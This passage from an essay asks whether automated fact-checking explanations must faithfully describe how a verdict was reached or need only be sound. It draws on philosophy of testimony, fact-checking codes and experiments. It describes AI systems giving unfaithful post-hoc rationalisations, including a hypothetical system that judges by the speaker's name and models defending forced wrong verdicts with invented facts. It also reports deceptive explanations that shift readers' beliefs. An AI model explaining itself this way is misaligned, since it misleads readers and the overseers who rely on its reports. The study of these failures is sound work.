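Reichenbach's own version is more complicated than the usual one. He wrote that actual thinking is vague and fluctuating and often skips steps a complete argument needs, so the theory of knowledge studies a "rational reconstruction", an orderly series of justifiable steps that replaces the real ones. His example is a mathematician who publishes a proof in a different form from the thinking that led to it. He argued that we can't object to a reconstruction just because nobody's thoughts followed it. P7's step-by-step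 article, written after chaotic research, is roughly this kind of reconstruction.

But Reichenbach also required the reconstruction to correspond to actual thinking. It supplies new steps between where the thinking started and where it ended, and it should express what the thinker really meant. A journalist who sees the two unemployment rates, 8.0% and 5.2%, might realise at once that the rate has not halved. If she then writes out the division, she has reconstructed her reasoning. System B started from Reed's name. A paragraph that begins with the official figures changes the starting point as well as the steps, so it is a new argument for the same verdict rather than a reconstruction of how the system reached it.

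Philosophers still disagree about how to draw the distinction. In *On the Fall of Reichenbach's Contexts*, Aufrecht (2018) reports Paul Hoyningen-Huene's suggestion that the distinction's core use is to separate descriptive from normative perspectives. In fact-checking, the descriptive question is what caused a verdict, and the normative question is whether the evidence justifies it. Separating these questions prevents confusion but does not settle which one a publisher must answer for readers.

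### The parity argument

A defender of the sound-argument view can use this distinction and the interviews to argue that an automated system's explanation need not be faithful. Readers judge a human fact-check by its evidence. They cannot see what went on in the fact-checker's mind, and the fact-checker may not know either, but the article can still justify the verdict. An automated system's explanation does the same job, so readers should judge it by its evidence too, unless there is a relevant difference between people and software.

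This parity argument works well against critics who object to any explanation that is neater than the process behind it, since they would have to reject P7's articles too. It is also persuasive for a single claim, because System B's paragraph of official figures refutes Reed just as well as the same paragraph from a journalist would.

The argument is weakest in its premise that readers judge human fact-checks by their evidence alone. Few readers open every source, and the rest rely on the publisher's procedures. The profession's written standards cover both those procedures and the articles.

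### What the fact-checkers' code requires

To be certified by the International Fact-Checking Network, an organisation must meet the 31 criteria in *The commitments of the Code of Principles*. Independent assessors examine each application, and an advisory board reviews their assessment.

As worded in February 2026, the principle on sources requires signatories to "provide all sources in enough detail that readers can replicate their work". The only exception is when this would put a source's safety at risk, and signatories must then give as much detail as they safely can. They must link to online sources, use the best available primary sources, and explain why if they have to rely on a secondary one. They must check every key element of a claim against more than one named source, unless only one relevant source exists. They must also disclose any interests that could affect a source's evidence.

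Under the principle on methodology, signatories "explain the methodology they use to select, research, write, edit, publish and correct" fact-checks. The organisation explains on its website how it generally selects, researches, writes and publishes them. Each fact-check must set out the relevant evidence that appears to support the claim and any that appears to undermine it. Where possible, the fact-checker should also seek evidence from the person who made the claim.

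The two principles do not require an article to say what first made its author suspicious, list dead ends, or describe how the author decided. The journalist who distrusted Reed and then found the official figures could fully comply with both. To this extent, the code supports the parity argument. It requires something close to soundness, with added rules to help readers repeat the work. It is stricter than soundness about contrary evidence, because signatories must include relevant evidence against their verdict even when it would not change the result.

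Other parts of the code do apply to how an organisation reaches its verdicts. Signatories must "let the evidence dictate the conclusions" and apply the same high standards to equivalent claims "regardless of who made the claim". An organisation that refuted Reed's claims because they were Reed's would break this rule even if every article it published were sound. An assessor could not detect this from one article and would have to compare how the organisation had treated similar claims by different speakers. So the profession already has a standard for what may determine a verdict, and System B would fail it, but the profession does not enforce that standard by requiring each article to describe its author's reasoning.

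The code does not mention artificial intelligence. According to *As threats grow, fact checkers double down on standards, IFCN report finds*, the network planned a full review of the code in 2025 and 2026 that would examine how generative AI tests the current standards.

### Safeguards behind a human verdict

Colleagues are probably the most important difference between a newsroom and System B. Everyone on P3's team has to agree before the organisation publishes an article, which he described as a way to reduce bias. P4 recalled redoing a fact-check about seven times as a story went through new drafts. Colleagues who do not share a journalist's hunch need evidence before they will agree, and if the evidence is weak the article does not appear in that form. The published verdict can therefore depend on the evidence even if the journalist's first suspicion did not, whereas System B would have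 published the same verdict whatever the figures were. This makes human explanations more faithful than the parity argument assumes, at least as accounts of why the organisation published a verdict.

A team can share a prejudice, and a freelance journalist may have no team. The participants also described their own procedures, which Warren and colleagues did not observe. Still, a process that requires agreement gives readers some reason to trust a tidy article, and a system with no such process has to give them a different reason.

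Human fact-checks also have accountable authors. The code requires signatories to state who exercises editorial control, publish the professional biographies of the people who play a significant part in the editorial output, and correct mistakes openly. Other journalists have made similar commitments. The Los Angeles Times' *Journalism’s ethics code gets an AI-era rewrite as trust in media craters* (2026) reports that the Society of Professional Journalists, an American association, kept "Be Accountable and Transparent" among its four principles when it redrafted its ethics code, partly in response to AI. Editor and Publisher's *SPJ overwhelmingly approves revisions to its Code of Ethics* reports that the members have approved the revision. The society's code is voluntary, but readers can question a named journalist, and a record of careless verdicts can damage a career, so journalists have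 a reason to be careful even in work that nobody sees. Software doesn't have a career at risk, so someone has to accept responsibility for its verdicts.

Sincerity is harder to apply to software. P3 wanted readers to see why a source "convinced us, so why should it convince them". He was describing his team's own reasons, and readers would feel cheated to learn that the source had convinced nobody. A language model may have no convictions to misreport, but its publisher can still misreport how it reached a verdict. The statement "Official figures refute this claim" describes only the evidence, while "Our system rated this claim false because official figures refute it" also describes the system, and is untrue of System B.

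Published methods raise a similar problem. Journalists know roughly what their organisation's procedure is and can notice when colleagues ignore it, but the publisher of System B might not know that the official statistics the software retrieves have no effect on its verdict. The publisher could then honestly write that the software compares claims with those statistics, and the methodology would be invented, as P4 feared, without anyone lying. P3 made a related complaint that AI tools may have a justification for their outputs but no "warrant", by which he seems to have meant a reason to rely on the tool itself.

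### Adding the same safeguards to software

A defender of the parity argument can reply that these safeguards are external to the fact-checker, and that a publisher could apply them to a machine too by naming a responsible editor, correcting errors, publishing its methods and keeping process records. P4 described working in this way. If a tool gave her sources, she would click through to each one and confirm what it said before using the content. Once an editor has done this and found the evidence sufficient, the published verdict is the editor's own and the explanation gives the editor's reasons. The software's basis for suggesting the verdict then matters little more than a colleague's reason for passing on a tip.

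Software could also fill the role of the colleagues who have to agree. A publisher might have a second system judge the evidence without access to the speaker's name or the first verdict, and publish only when the two verdicts match. On Reed's claim, the second system would compare 8.0% with 5.2% and refute it. If the rate had halved, the second system's verdict would differ from System B's, and the publisher would not publish the wrong verdict. Publication would then depend on the figures, much as it does in P3's team.

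This works only if the second system is properly independent. If it receives only the evidence System B collected, a one-sided search will mislead both. Two systems built on the same language model may also agree because they make the same mistakes. A human editor is more independent but slower, so a publisher will be tempted to let one editor approve hundreds of verdicts without opening the sources. Someone would then be responsible for the verdicts, but they would get very little checking. Warren and colleagues warn that relying on algorithms could erode public trust if people think media institutions are abdicating their responsibilities.

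The scale of automation also makes a hidden bias more harmful. One journalist's dislike of Reed affects only the articles she works on, whereas System B's shortcut affects every claim by Reed that any user submits. But the shortcut is easier to test for. A publisher can submit the same claim under another councillor's name and compare the verdicts, which it cannot do with a journalist who remembers the first check. Treating people and software alike could therefore mean testing software more strictly, since the code already forbids verdicts that depend on the speaker and a publisher can test software for this.

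## The case for requiring only a sound argument

The parity argument depends on a comparison with journalists, who work with safeguards that software may lack. The sound-argument view also has a more direct defence, which starts from what readers need:

1. Readers want to know whether the claim is true, not how the model works.
2. A sound argument settles whether the claim is true, whatever its origin.
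3. Readers, or someone acting for them, can recognise a sound argument.
4. So a report on what drove the verdict adds nothing that readers need.

If this is right, an explanation that is sound but unfaithful gives readers everything they could reasonably ask for. Premise 4 follows partly from the other three, but it also assumes that readers need only an answer about the specific claim being checked. Premise 3 has to be tested through experiments with readers, while the others depend more on argument.

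### What readers want to know

Someone who looks up Councillor Reed's claim wants to know about unemployment in the city. Fact-checkers seem to write for this reader. In interviews with Warren and colleagues, they described giving the public a clear and logical argument from the evidence, and two of them valued labels such as "true" and "half-true" because people understand them instantly. This supports premise 1 only indirectly, because it comes from fact-checkers, not readers.

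The premise is less secure for readers who do not check anything. A reader with no time to open the statistics office's table still has to decide whether to believe the verdict, and one way to decide is to ask how well the software handles claims about statistics. She then cares about the software, though only as a means of finding out about unemployment. Readers can ignore the software only if the explanation answers their question without their having to trust the software.

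### Knowledge from a speaker who lacks it

A reader who does check will find premise 2 hard to dispute, because an unemployment rate of 5.2% is 65% of a rate of 8.0% regardless of who does the calculation. Rejecting the argument because System B started from Reed's name would be a genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a conclusion by its origin instead of by the reasons for it.

But most readers take at least part of an explanation on trust. Philosophers call a belief testimonial when someone forms it by accepting what another person tells them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* discusses whether the hearer needs grounds for thinking the speaker reliable, or whether it is enough that the speaker is reliable. It also discusses whether the speaker must know what they are telling the hearer. Robert Audi and others have held that nobody can pass on knowledge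 they do not have. If they are right, premise 2 is doubtful. System B refuted Reed's claim because of his name, which is no basis for knowledge about unemployment, so readers who took its word would not gain knowledge either.

Jennifer Lackey's best-known counterexample, quoted in full in Carter and Nickel's *On Testimony and Transmission*, is about a fourth-grade teacher called Stella. Stella is a creationist, so she thinks evolutionary theory is false. She admits that the scientific evidence is overwhelmingly against her and that her view rests on faith, but she thinks a teacher's duty is to present what the evidence best supports. She prepares reliable notes from reliable library sources and tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. The pupils believe her and from then on seem to know it, although Stella doesn't know it herself because she doesn't believe it.

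Stella's lesson resembles a sound but unfaithful explanation because it makes a good case for a conclusion without describing how she formed her own view. Philosophers have replied to the example in several ways, with different consequences for software.

Paul Faulkner grants that Stella lacks the knowledge but points out that someone earlier in the chain has it, such as the people she learned the theory from. On this account, a system could pass on the unemployment figures because the statisticians know them. Sebastian Kletzl argues that Stella is really telling her pupils what the experts say, which she does know. A system does the same openly when it begins an explanation with "According to the statistics office".

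Carter and Nickel answer Faulkner with a version in which nobody in the chain believes the conclusion. Bella, a creationist researcher, finds fossils that establish it by scientific standards, writes a report she doesn't believe and shows it only to Stella, who teaches it. Tyler Burge had defended the requirement that someone in the chain must know, but he gave it up because of examples like this. Since others could object that Stella would have met the same conclusion in any textbook, Carter and Nickel also invent a case with a new discovery. A religious physicist observes a particle whose existence contradicts his faith, two equally religious physicists repeat the experiment and referee the paper, and Stella teaches the result. None of them believes it, yet the pupils still seem to learn something.

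Audi's reply matters most for fact-checking. He suggests that Stella would teach whatever the school required, true or false. Pupils who rely on her word alone are right by luck and lack knowledge. They may have knowledge if they also have reason to think that the school teaches only truths, but that knowledge does not come from her testimony alone.

System B has this fault, because it would have refuted Reed's claim even if unemployment had halved. Lackey's Stella doesn't, at least as far as the evidence is concerned. Her beliefs don't influence the lesson, but the books do, and she would have taught something else if they had supported it. So the example shows that a speaker can pass on knowledge without believing it, but not that anyone can safely rely on a speaker who would have said the same thing whatever the evidence.

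A publisher can make software work more like Stella by publishing System B's verdict only if a second, independent system agrees. The explanation might still misdescribe how System B chose that verdict, but it would not appear if unemployment had halved. For readers who trust the text, then, its origin matters only in whether the argument would still have appeared if the evidence had been different. Readers who can verify the answer themselves do not have to rely on this.

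### Explanations as something to check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a theory of why so many experiments had found that explanations did not improve people's decisions. It considers a situation in which an AI system recommends an answer to a single question, perhaps with an explanation, and a person makes the final decision. The goal is for the person and the system together to do better than either would alone, which is called complementary performance. Fok and Weld argue that explanations contribute to this only so far as they let the person verify the recommended answer. They call faithfulness "largely irrelevant".

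In the main example, a system reports that a maze has a path from its entrance to its exit. Without an explanation, a person must either solve the maze or trust the system blindly. If the system highlights a path, the person can trace it to see whether it crosses a wall. They accept the answer if the path works and solve the maze themselves if it doesn't.

People can benefit from such explanations even if the system is usually wrong. Fok and Weld imagine someone who can classify 80% of images correctly on her own. She gets help from a system that is right only 10% of the time, but she can always verify its answers. She accepts the correct 10% and classifies the other 90% herself, so her expected accuracy is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%.

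Fok and Weld compare the highlighted path to a certificate in computer science. Some problems are hard to solve, but a proposed solution is easy to check. One such problem is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. Finding such a colouring may take exponential time, meaning the work can multiply with each added point, but checking one only requires looking at each connection once. The colouring is a certificate that the problem has a solution, and it is just as good if someone found it by luck, which is premise 2 in its most convincing form.

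Explanations of the same type can differ in how much they let people verify. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, a system answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that gives his birthplace, so readers can confirm the answer. In another, a system wrongly labels a film review positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. Those words may have driven the label, so the highlights could be entirely faithful, but they leave out that the review goes on to call the film terrible. Reed's claim is more like the Einstein question, as long as readers trust the statistics office.

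An unfaithful explanation can still help people verify an answer. Fok and Weld cite Daniel Kahneman's view that people often reach an answer by fast intuition and then justify it with slower reasoning. The justification doesn't describe how they found the answer, but it is useful if it lets others verify the answer. A printout of every weight in a large linear model would be faithful but useless for verifying an answer.

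The evidence for the theory is a table of 29 results from 25 papers, published between 2017 and 2023, which divide as follows:

| Did the explanation allow verification? | Did people and AI together beat either alone? | Results |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 21 |
| No | Yes, but they also did so without the explanation | 3 |
| Yes | Yes | 5 |

The five successes came from maze solving, trivia questions, questions answered from Wikipedia, and two sets of multiple-choice questions where people could query the system. Most of the failures involved explanations that showed which input features had influenced the model, in tasks such as predicting whether a defendant would reoffend.

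The match between verification and success is perfect, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were public, so knowing the results may have influenced them. The table shows that describing the model rarely helped, but it doesn't show whether faithfulness matters when an explanation is verifiable. Fok and Weld do cite two studies that found no significant difference in people's decisions between models that were interpretable in themselves and models that needed an approximate explanation added afterwards. None of the 29 results concerns explanations of fact-checking verdicts, although the trivia and Wikipedia questions are fairly close.

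### Later evidence on the theory

One experiment fits the theory well. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge answers that an AI system had supposedly taken from science news articles. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the whole article, another had the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer, and a third had an explanation from a language model told to justify the answer. People with the paragraphs judged about as accurately as those with the whole article, and faster. People with the explanations were also fast, but they missed more errors. There were preliminary signs that they relied on the system too much especially when the answers were complex.

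For some wrong answers, the model generated an explanation of why the answer was incorrect instead of a defense of it. Its defenses of wrong answers could not have been sound, so this result doesn't show that sound explanations are harmful. It does suggest that quoting the source helps readers more than describing it.

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a model's justifications let someone else tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The score gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, and to answers that are easy and hard to judge without the justification. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. Models that answered more accurately tended to score lower, mostly because their wrong answers were harder to detect. For factual questions, rewriting the justifications in a clearer style made no consistent difference. Scores rose, by 0.03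 to 0.09, only when a stronger model checked each factual statement and marked the doubtful ones in the text.

Language models did nearly all the judging in this research. In a small test, 19 students judged answers to mathematics problems, and justifications slightly lowered their accuracy, from 83.6% to 80.9%. The factual results still fit the comparison with certificates. A path through a maze contains everything needed to check it, but checking a paragraph about history or medicine requires evidence from outside the text.

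Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 people logic questions from the American law school admission test, with recommendations from a system that was right 60% of the time. People who saw only the recommendation got 48.5% right, compared with 72.5% for those who also read a language model's explanation and 55.5% for those who read one written by human experts. The study had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether people and AI together beat people alone, but the group with the model's explanations scored higher than the system did alone. On visual puzzles, explanations gave no benefit over the recommendation alone.

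The theory fits both findings if people can check a chain of verbal logic more easily than a description of a visual pattern. But Cohen and colleagues took their expert explanations from an earlier study of logical reasoning, and Fok and Weld's table classifies those explanations as not allowing verification. Perhaps the newer model's explanations did allow it. Without a way to measure verifiability separately from people's performance, one could defend the theory this way after almost any result.

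In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) reject the theory. They argue that verifiability matches usefulness only so far as an explanation directly reveals the answer, and that explanations can also help people use other information better. They reanalysed two experiments from the table. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, and highlighting the words that influenced the model improved their accuracy by 10 percentage points, although these highlights do not let anyone verify that a review is fake. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and four types of explanation changed their accuracy by at most two points.

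Fok and Weld could answer that the hotel study found only an improvement in accuracy, not complementary performance. The gain may also have had little to do with what the highlights revealed, since highlighting random words improved accuracy by 7 points. Random highlights are unfaithful, so it would be hard to argue from this result that readers need faithful ones.

### Whether a report on the model adds anything

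Premise 4 is correct for a reader who has fully verified an answer. Once someone has confirmed that unemployment fell by 35%, they learn nothing more about unemployment from finding out that System B based its verdict on Reed's name.

Fok and Weld limit their argument to a single isolated decision. They accept that faithful explanations may help someone learn over time what a system does well, and they think such explanations may also be useful for finding faults in a model and for regulatory audits. Premise 4 is broader because it covers everything readers need, and many readers will use the same system again.

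Information about the system can matter even for a single claim if the reader is still checking it. Guo, Ustun and Hullman point out that a general summary of a system's accuracy reveals little about a particular answer, but can prompt people to rely more on their own knowledge. A notice that System B refutes nearly everything Reed says would work this way. It contains no evidence about unemployment, but a sensible reader would open the official table in response.

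The scope of premise 4 therefore depends on how completely readers can verify a verdict from its explanation. They can compare the explanation with its sources, but they may not be able to tell from it what is missing.

### Three trials out of twelve

Suppose someone claims that a dietary supplement improves memory. Of twelve trials of similar size and quality, nine found no effect and three found an improvement. An automated system rates the claim "supported" and explains: "Three randomised trials found that people who took the supplement remembered more than people who took a placebo." The explanation links to the three trials and describes each accurately, but it omits the other nine, and the verdict is wrong.

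This explanation is unsound by the definition used here, because it leaves out available evidence that would change the verdict, so it also fails on the sound-argument view. But the example is a problem for the words "whatever its origin" in premise 2. If researchers had run only those three trials, the same text would have been sound. A reader can't tell which is the case from the text or the linked trials, because the difference lies in how the explanation came to cite those three trials.

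Suppose the trials are independent, and each has an 80% chance of finding an improvement if the supplement works and a 20% chance if it doesn't. Each positive trial then multiplies the odds that the supplement works by four, and each negative trial divides them by four.

If the three trials are the only ones, or if the system drew them at random, they multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 4, or 64. Suppose instead that the system looks through twelve trials and cites three positive ones whenever it can find them. It will almost certainly find three if the supplement works, but it will also do so 44% of the time if the supplement does nothing. Seeing the three citations should therefore multiply a reader's odds by only about 2.3. The full set, with three positive trials and nine negative ones, divides the odds by 4,096.

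An argument that uses three trials to show a supplement's effect also needs a premise about how the trials were selected, for instance that a thorough search found no others. All the premises of a sound argument are true, so this one must be too. Because that premise describes what the system did, a sound argument must be accurate about at least part of the system's process.

If soundness depends only on which trials exist, a one-sided search can still produce a sound explanation when there is no contrary evidence to find. That explanation would be sound by luck, though, and a reader who trusted it would be like one of Stella's pupils if Stella taught whatever the school required.

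Fok and Weld's mazes have the same limitation. A valid path proves that the maze has a solution, but an invalid path doesn't prove that it has none. Fok and Weld also imagine a maze with three exits, where the question is which is nearest. They predict that showing only the path to the recommended exit would not help people enough, but that showing the shortest path to each exit would. The three favourable trials are like the path to one exit. They prove that some trials found an improvement, but the verdict depends on how they compare with the other trials.

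*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which a judge questioned a single, better-informed adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. When the advisers were human, many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

### An honest account of the search

Defenders of the sound-argument view can accept the objection and keep most of their position. They can argue that the supplement example calls for an honest account of the search. A better explanation would be: "We searched two trial registers for randomised trials of this supplement and found twelve. Nine found no effect and three found an improvement." The statement about the search has to be true, and anyone can test it by repeating the search. The explanation doesn't have to describe the model's internals, such as which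 words in the claim influenced the model or whether it had settled on a verdict before the search began.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends a similar condition for software review. Reviewers should be shown a selection of material only if they can still reach what was left out and can inspect the rule used to select it. In the supplement example, a process record listing all twelve trials would meet the first requirement, and a stated reason for excluding any of them would meet the second.

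A reader could also select which evidence to check. Zhang and colleagues study what they call verifiability without transparency, in which a person who cannot see inside a model chooses what to check before deciding whether to accept its claim. In their example, a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and the organiser checks one requirement at random against fixed records. If there are 20 requirements and the schedule violates at least one, the check has at least a 1 in 20 chance of exposing a violation, however the model responds. Further checks raise the chance. A reader who picked three of the twelve supplement trials at random would have only a 1 in 220 chance of getting exactly the three positive ones.

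This protection depends on a complete list of trials that the system cannot edit, and on a reader who checks correctly. Zhang and colleagues prove their guarantees mathematically for given rates of human error. They did not measure how often people make such errors, because language models played both roles in their simulations.

The distinction between the search and the model's internals is clear when a register lists all the evidence, but less clear when a language model writes the search queries and decides which results are relevant, as in ClaimCheck. Suppose the system finds all twelve trials but excludes nine as too small, although the three it cites are no larger. A reader with a full record of the process can see that the system applied its size rule unevenly, and doesn't need to know why. If the rule were good and the system applied it evenly, the rule would justify the exclusions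 even if something else had caused them.

But no register lists the evidence on whether a politician is honest. There may be hundreds of relevant articles, and nobody will read everything the system set aside, so readers have to rely on its stated rule for selecting sources. If that rule is "we looked for the most authoritative sources", but the politician's name led the system to search only for unfavourable ones, the account of the search is false. To correct it, the publisher would have to disclose the influence of the name, which also led to the verdict.

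## Whether readers can tell a sound argument from a convincing one

An honest account of the search helps only if someone can judge the argument built on it. The third premise of the sound-argument view is that readers can do this, or that someone can do it for them. If people accept a convincing explanation of a wrong verdict as readily as a sound explanation of a right one, requiring soundness does little to protect them. The danger depends on how often a system can write a passable argument for a wrong verdict and how often anyone notices.

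### Arguing for a verdict chosen in advance

In *Reasoning or Rationalization*, Jacob Devasier also studied how LLaDA defends wrong verdicts. Because this model does not write word by word, an experimenter can fix any part of its output, such as the verdict, and let it fill in the rest. The test used the 500 development claims of AVeriTeC, a dataset of real-world claims. Each claim comes with evidence, written as questions and answers, and a human annotator's explanation. LLaDA had to choose between "supported" and "refuted" and explain its choice in about 48 tokens, or a sentence or two.

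LLaDA normally fixed its verdict early, even when prompted to explain first, so Devasier delayed the verdict until the model had written a set share of the explanation. Accuracy stayed at about 86% when that share was a quarter, but fell to 79.2% at half and 71.9% at nine tenths. The model often predicted the right verdict early, then switched to a wrong one as the explanation grew. Text written before the verdict therefore did affect it, mostly by making it less accurate.

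In the next experiment, Devasier inserted the wrong verdict for each claim and had LLaDA write the explanation. In 44% of cases, the explanation contradicted the inserted verdict and supported the right one. In the other 56%, it supported the wrong verdict, with logical errors in 37% of all cases, invented facts in 13%, and other faults in 6%. A larger language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, sorted the explanations into these categories.

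One claim was that the United Nations had removed Jammu and Kashmir from its list of unresolved disputes. According to the evidence, the region had never been on the Security Council's agenda and appeared in a separate category. LLaDA's explanation used the fact that the dispute had never been on the agenda as proof that the United Nations had removed it. Another claim gave the correct date for Amy Coney Barrett's confirmation to the US Supreme Court, October 26, 2020. The evidence confirmed her appointment but gave no date, and LLaDA's explanation used an invented date, September 26, to argue against the claim.

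Finally, Devasier gave these explanations back to LLaDA, with words such as "true" and "refuted" hidden, and asked only for the verdict. LLaDA was right 57.3% of the time, compared with 97.1% when it read the human annotators' explanations. The 57.3% combines 17.2% accuracy on true claims with 73.4% on false ones, which implies that about 71% of the claims were false. Refuting every claim would therefore have scored higher than LLaDA did, at about 71%.

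### Faults that a strict check could find

Most of LLaDA's rationalisations, 50 of the 56 percentage points, contained logical errors or invented facts. A reader could in principle have caught these by comparing each sentence with the evidence and each step with the one before. This supports the sound-argument view, because it suggests that a model defending a wrong verdict often has to say something false or draw a conclusion that doesn't follow. A strict check of soundness would reject both.

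But finding faults was easier for the judge than it would be for a reader. Its instructions described some of the faults as supporting "the incorrect verdict", so it apparently knew that the verdict was wrong. The instructions also included a category for cherry-picked evidence, but the published results don't show how many explanations fell into it. Every sentence of a cherry-picked explanation can be true, so a reader might not realize that facts are missing, whereas the judge could look for them in the evidence supplied with the claim.

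The experiment also tested only one small model, which chose between two labels using evidence supplied to it. A system that searches for its own evidence can err by missing relevant evidence, and a larger model might make fewer obvious mistakes when it justifies a wrong verdict.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, found similar faults in five other small models. They asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about sport was plausible, and, while the models wrote out their reasoning, altered their internal activity to push them towards the opposite answer. When a model switched to the wrong answer, its reasoning tended to contain a false premise, a conclusion that did not follow, or both. One model, pushed to accept a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi, wrote that he was a basketball player. The method rarely changed the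 answers of the one tested model that had been trained to reason at length, so the result may not extend to such models.

On questions like these, a wrong answer cannot follow from true premises by valid reasoning, so the text must contain a fault. Cox and colleagues note that sound reasoning should not occur when a model has been pushed into a wrong answer. Fact-checking arguments are usually inductive, so a wrong verdict does not guarantee that the text contains such a fault. For example, a reader checking for false statements and bad logic would not have found the problem with the explanation that cited only three of the twelve supplement trials.

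### What a passable argument is worth

A simple calculation shows how much confidence a reader should gain from seeing a good-looking argument. Call an argument passable if someone who skims it would find nothing obviously wrong. Suppose that 85% of a system's verdicts are right, and that a passable argument accompanies 95% of its right verdicts and 56% of its wrong ones. Suppose also that a strict check could cut the 56% to 14% by rejecting three quarters of the bad arguments. For 1,000 verdicts, the numbers are:

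| | Right verdicts | Wrong verdicts | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All verdicts | 850 | 150 | 85% |
| With a passable argument | 808 | 84 | 91% |
| With an argument that survives the check | 808 | 21 | 97% |

A passable argument raises the reader's confidence in a verdict only from 85% to about 91%, because the system can also produce such an argument for more than half of its wrong verdicts. The check raises confidence to about 97%.

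The lack of a passable argument is more informative, since only about 39% of the roughly 108 verdicts without one are right. A publisher could therefore treat a weak or self-contradictory explanation as a warning and have a person check the claim.

A strict check would probably reject some good arguments too. If only 80% of the correct verdicts passed, the published verdicts would still be correct about 97% of the time, but the publisher would have to hold back 170 of the 850 correct verdicts.

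These figures are illustrative. The 56% comes from verdicts that Devasier forced on LLaDA. A system that reaches a wrong verdict by itself may produce a passable argument for it more often, because the explanation can include whatever misled the system. If 90% of wrong verdicts came with a passable argument, seeing one would raise confidence in the verdict only from 85% to 86%. The benefit of the check also depends on someone catching three quarters of the bad arguments, and experiments give little reason to expect that from readers who have only the explanation.

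### Readers who see only the explanation

For *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (2024), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues recruited 1,192 Americans to judge news headlines or trivia. The published version, *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), covers the 589 who judged headlines. They each rated 20 headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), received feedback from an AI system and could then revise their rating. Some saw only a label, true or false, while others also saw an explanation by GPT-3. About half of the feedback was wrong.

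In the regression estimates, a wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation that argued for the wrong label moved belief further in the wrong direction, by another 0.32 points for false headlines and 0.72 for true ones.

Readers did notice some faults. Danry and colleagues sorted the explanations by whether the label would follow if the explanation were true. Belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when the explanation failed this test than when it passed. For true headlines the difference was not statistically significant. An explanation could pass the test and still be unsound, because its premises could be false. Readers may find a gap in the logic easier to spot than a false premise, because the gap is visible in the text, while recognizing a false premise requires outside knowledge.

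People who scored higher on a short test of reflective thinking were not significantly less affected by deceptive explanations. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline were slightly more likely to believe it when it was false and came with a deceptive explanation, though their actual knowledge was not tested.

The result in the title, that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest ones, is less secure. Danry and colleagues did not preregister this comparison. People who already leaned towards the truth also had less room to move further, which could produce the same pattern. The researchers also filtered the explanations for quality and included far more wrong ones than a useful fact-checking system would produce. The experiment therefore shows how a persuasive bad explanation can affect beliefs, but gives little indication of how often readers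 would meet one.

### Readers who can compare explanations with passages

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compares explanations with the material they were based on. In its experiment, 80 crowdworkers each judged 20 claims from a game in which people wrote statements based on Wikipedia to fool other players. One group saw only the claims. The other groups also saw either ten Wikipedia passages, an explanation that GPT-3.5 had written from those passages, both, or a pair of explanations arguing for and against the claim.

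Overall, people with the explanation judged 74% of the claims correctly and people with the passages 73%, compared with 59% for those who had neither. Explanations were also much faster, at about one minute per claim against two and a half for the passages. The danger appears only when the claims are divided by whether GPT-3.5's single explanation gave the right answer, which it did 78% of the time:

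| What people saw | Correct judgements when the explanation was right | Correct judgements when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanation and passages | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

When the explanation was wrong, people who read it did worse than people who had no help, and worse than chance. They also spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which suggests they did not examine the wrong ones more closely. Showing them the passages as well did not significantly improve their accuracy on claims with wrong explanations, even though the passages often contained what they needed to find the mistake.

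People who caught a wrong explanation most often noticed that it contradicted itself. One true claim was that Charles Evans Hughes, a former US chief justice, died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. GPT-3.5 labeled the claim false, but then gave an explanation in which he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. One participant remarked that the explanation seemed to agree with the claim. LLaDA's explanations also often contradicted the verdict they were supposed to support.

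Asking for arguments on both sides makes such failures easier to see. Sometimes GPT-3.5 could not argue for the wrong side and agreed with the right one, and people took the agreement as their answer. But the method failed when the model invented something plausible. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history by number of wins. The supporting argument repeated that he was third and the opposing one put him fifth, each citing Wikipedia. Readers could not tell which was right without checking Wikipedia themselves. When the single explanation was right, showing arguments for both sides instead lowered readers' accuracy from 87% to 73%.

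These percentages come from groups of only 16 people and a model from the summer of 2023, so they do not describe current systems. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so someone who simply believed them would be right more often. But the remaining mistakes may be harder to spot, as Zhu and colleagues found when they compared models of different accuracy.

### More recent experiments

In *Beyond Transparency*, Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues (2025) tested a total of 406 crowdworkers and professional journalists. Everyone saw news articles with a truthfulness rating from an AI system. One group saw nothing else, a second saw highlighted passages and a readability score, and a third saw an explanation in ordinary prose. Human experts wrote the explanations, drawing on the fact-checking site Snopes, to imitate what an ideal system might produce.

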